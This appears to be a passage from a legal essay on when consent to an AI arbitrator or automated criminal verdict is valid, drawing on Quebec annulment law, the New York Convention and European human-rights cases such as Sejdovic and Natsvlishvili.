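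The court relied on what the parties had agreed, so its reasoning could support an award by an AI arbitrator that the parties had actually chosen. Arbitration Matters draws this conclusion and expects very little room for annulment in such a case. It also warns that parties who cannot see how the software reaches its conclusions may not be exercising much autonomy when they choose it. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the Quebec ground for annulment closely mirrors provisions in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, and in a model law that many countries have adopted, so courts elsewhere might follow the same reasoning. But the treaty lets a country refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its public policy, so a company that wins before an agreed AI arbitrator could still be unable to collect the money abroad.

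Osman's case also raises the question of whose agreement counts. An association had negotiated the arbitration procedure with the health ministry, and the result bound all its members. If the association had accepted an AI arbitrator to save money, that would have bound Osman too. A business that joined voluntarily can probably accept this, but a courier whose union agreed to let software hear his dismissal case might reasonably want to be asked himself.

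### An automated verdict under the European test

Suppose a country's law lets a defendant charged with burglary choose between an automated verdict today and a four-month wait in custody for a human judge. He says he is innocent and wants the automated verdict. The European court does not seem to have decided such a case, but *Sejdovic* supplies the test.

A defendant can make his waiver of a human judge unequivocal by signing a clear statement after talking to a lawyer. He does not know how often the software convicts innocent people, but a defendant who gives up a jury does not know how often judges do so either, and courts accept that waiver. Not knowing the error rate therefore can't by itself invalidate a waiver, though it is a reason to demand more safeguards.

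It is harder to say whether he agrees freely. Like Pechstein, he has a lot to lose by refusing. But the European court accepts plea bargains, which can put even more pressure on a defendant. In *Natsvlishvili and Togonidze v. Georgia* (2014), it required that the defendant accept the bargain voluntarily and with full knowledge of the facts and consequences, and that a court review both its content and the way the parties reached it. An automated verdict would presumably require at least the same safeguards. A human judge would then have to question the defendant before the software could try him, and she should ask whether he would still choose the software if he could wait at home. If he wouldn't, the state should consider releasing him until trial before it accepts his waiver.

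The most useful safeguard would be a new trial before a human judge if the software convicts him. In Germany, a judge can already issue a penal order for a minor offence based on the written file, without a hearing, and the accused has two weeks to object and get an ordinary trial. If the defendant could reject an automated conviction in the same way, he would have given up very little, and an acquittal would free him four months early. The prosecution might also want a human trial after an acquittal. If the law allowed that, either side could reject the software's verdict, and the state would save time only when both accepted it.

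A criminal defendant's agreement to a final automated verdict with no human appeal would probably be invalid because it conflicts with the public interest. A court convicts on behalf of the public, who have not agreed to the waiver, and it may owe them a human judgment too. The defendant also has no alternative to a court. Two builders who give up a judge can get an enforceable award from an arbitrator, but no country lets a prosecutor and a defendant settle a burglary charge by private arbitration. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights also described a tribunal as a body of judges chosen for their competence and moral integrity. The court had human judges in mind, and software may turn out to be competent, but it is hard to see what would count as moral integrity in software.

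The objection is weaker for small penalties. If a driver accepts an automated decision about a 60-euro parking fine, with no appeal, the public loses little, and few people would feel that the state had failed to take her seriously. But a burglary conviction can send someone to prison and affect his life for years. The first condition of the test is as easy to meet for the burglary as for the fine, so the reason a signature is enough for the fine but not for the burglary must lie in the other two conditions.
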